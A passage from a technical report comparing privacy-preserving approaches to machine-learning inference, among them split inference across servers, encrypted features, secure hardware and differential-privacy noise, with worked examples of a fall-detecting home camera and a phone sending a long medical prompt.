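Most of the protection comes from scattering the patches. Without that step, SSIM rose to 0.909 and accuracy to 96.37%, while removing the noise raised SSIM only to 0.476. PrivDFS has no ε or other formal guarantee. In a stronger version, each user has a secret key that determines how the device scrambles the features. An attacker with that key and unlimited training data achieved an SSIM of 0.77.

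Liu and colleagues also report that a single share gives about 10% accuracy on ten classes, the same as guessing. They appear to have tested the existing server networks, which were trained together, so a classifier trained on one share might do better.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Whom the user must trust | Accuracy | Delay | Device's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model on the device | The device | Full accuracy of a model that fits | No network delay | The whole model |
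| Encrypted features, Li and colleagues | The device | 88.5% on CIFAR-10, against 93.4% for the ordinary network | 17 minutes per picture on average, in a large batch | First layers and 17 seconds of encryption |
| Secure hardware | The device, the chip's designer and whoever approves the software | Full | Similar to an ordinary cloud service | Checks an attestation and encrypts a message |
| Separate servers, PrivDFS | The device, and operators who must not pool shares | 92.5% on CIFAR-10, against 96.8% undefended | A round trip to several servers | One layer, some mixing and a small final step |
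| Noise on features at ε = 1 | The device | At most 23% on ten classes | Similar to ordinary split inference | First layers |

With encryption or noise, the user doesn't have to trust the server with the input, but still relies on it to compute the answer correctly. Li and colleagues assume that the server follows the computation correctly.

### Where products add noise

Protopia AI's Stained Glass Transform is the commercial product closest to adding noise to features. It applies a learned, random change to a prompt's embeddings before the model receives them. The company estimates privacy using mutual information, an average measure that Shredder also uses.

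Huawei's MindSpore software adds noise to a model's output instead. Its *Horizontal Federated-Local Differential Privacy Inference Result Protection* describes a tool for checking the progress of federated training. Phones run the latest model, add Laplace noise to its class probabilities and send the results to a server. With the example settings, 90% of the noise values are smaller than 0.00001 in magnitude, so the probabilities barely change. The stated ε is 230,260, but that calculation assumes an L1 sensitivity of 1. The probability lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ by 2 in L1 distance, so the correct ε is about 460,520.

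| Product | Where the noise is | Published ε |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced Visual Search | Traffic, as fake queries | 0.8 per photo library |
| Private Cloud Compute | None described | None |
| Private AI Compute | Counts and other combined usage statistics | None |
| Stained Glass Transform | Features | None |
| MindSpore | Class probabilities | 230,260 in the example |

No company appears to offer a product that adds noise to a query's features and publishes an ε for it.

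### A home camera with an alarm

Suppose a camera checks one frame a second for falls. If the designer spreads a privacy budget of ε = 1 over a day of noisy features, even a server with ideal features would be right on only about 50.02% of frames. Allowing ε = 19 for every frame could raise that to 95%, but the server would still give about 180 false alarms an hour unless it combined frames. Encryption would be too slow, because Li's system takes 17 minutes per picture and would need nearly three years to process one day of frames.

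The camera should run the whole detector itself. In Arden's tests, MobileNet took about 41 milliseconds per picture on a 2016 phone, so even modest hardware can probably process one picture a second. The camera can then send an encrypted alarm to a relative's phone. To hide when alarms happen, it can send a message of the same length every ten seconds, whether or not anyone has fallen.

LDP becomes useful if the manufacturer wants to know how common falls are. Each camera already detects falls on the device, so it can use randomized response to report once a day whether one occurred. With a million homes and ε = 1 per report, the typical error in the estimated share of homes with a fall is about 0.1 percentage points.

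### A phone sending a long prompt

Suppose someone wants help with a 1,000-token letter about a medical dispute. Noise that protects the whole letter at ε = 1 would also prevent a useful reply. Encryption would take too long. At the speed Li and colleagues measured for fully connected layers, a model with 8 billion parameters would need nearly a week to process the letter before starting a reply, not counting the steps that are hardest to encrypt.

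A model on the phone is the best choice if it can do the job. Otherwise, secure hardware is the best option, preferably a service whose software outsiders can inspect and whose attestations the phone checks itself. Before sending the letter, the phone can pad it to a standard length and can replace names to limit the harm if the hardware fails. Someone who can't risk the provider reading the letter is better off with the model on the phone, even if its answers are worse.
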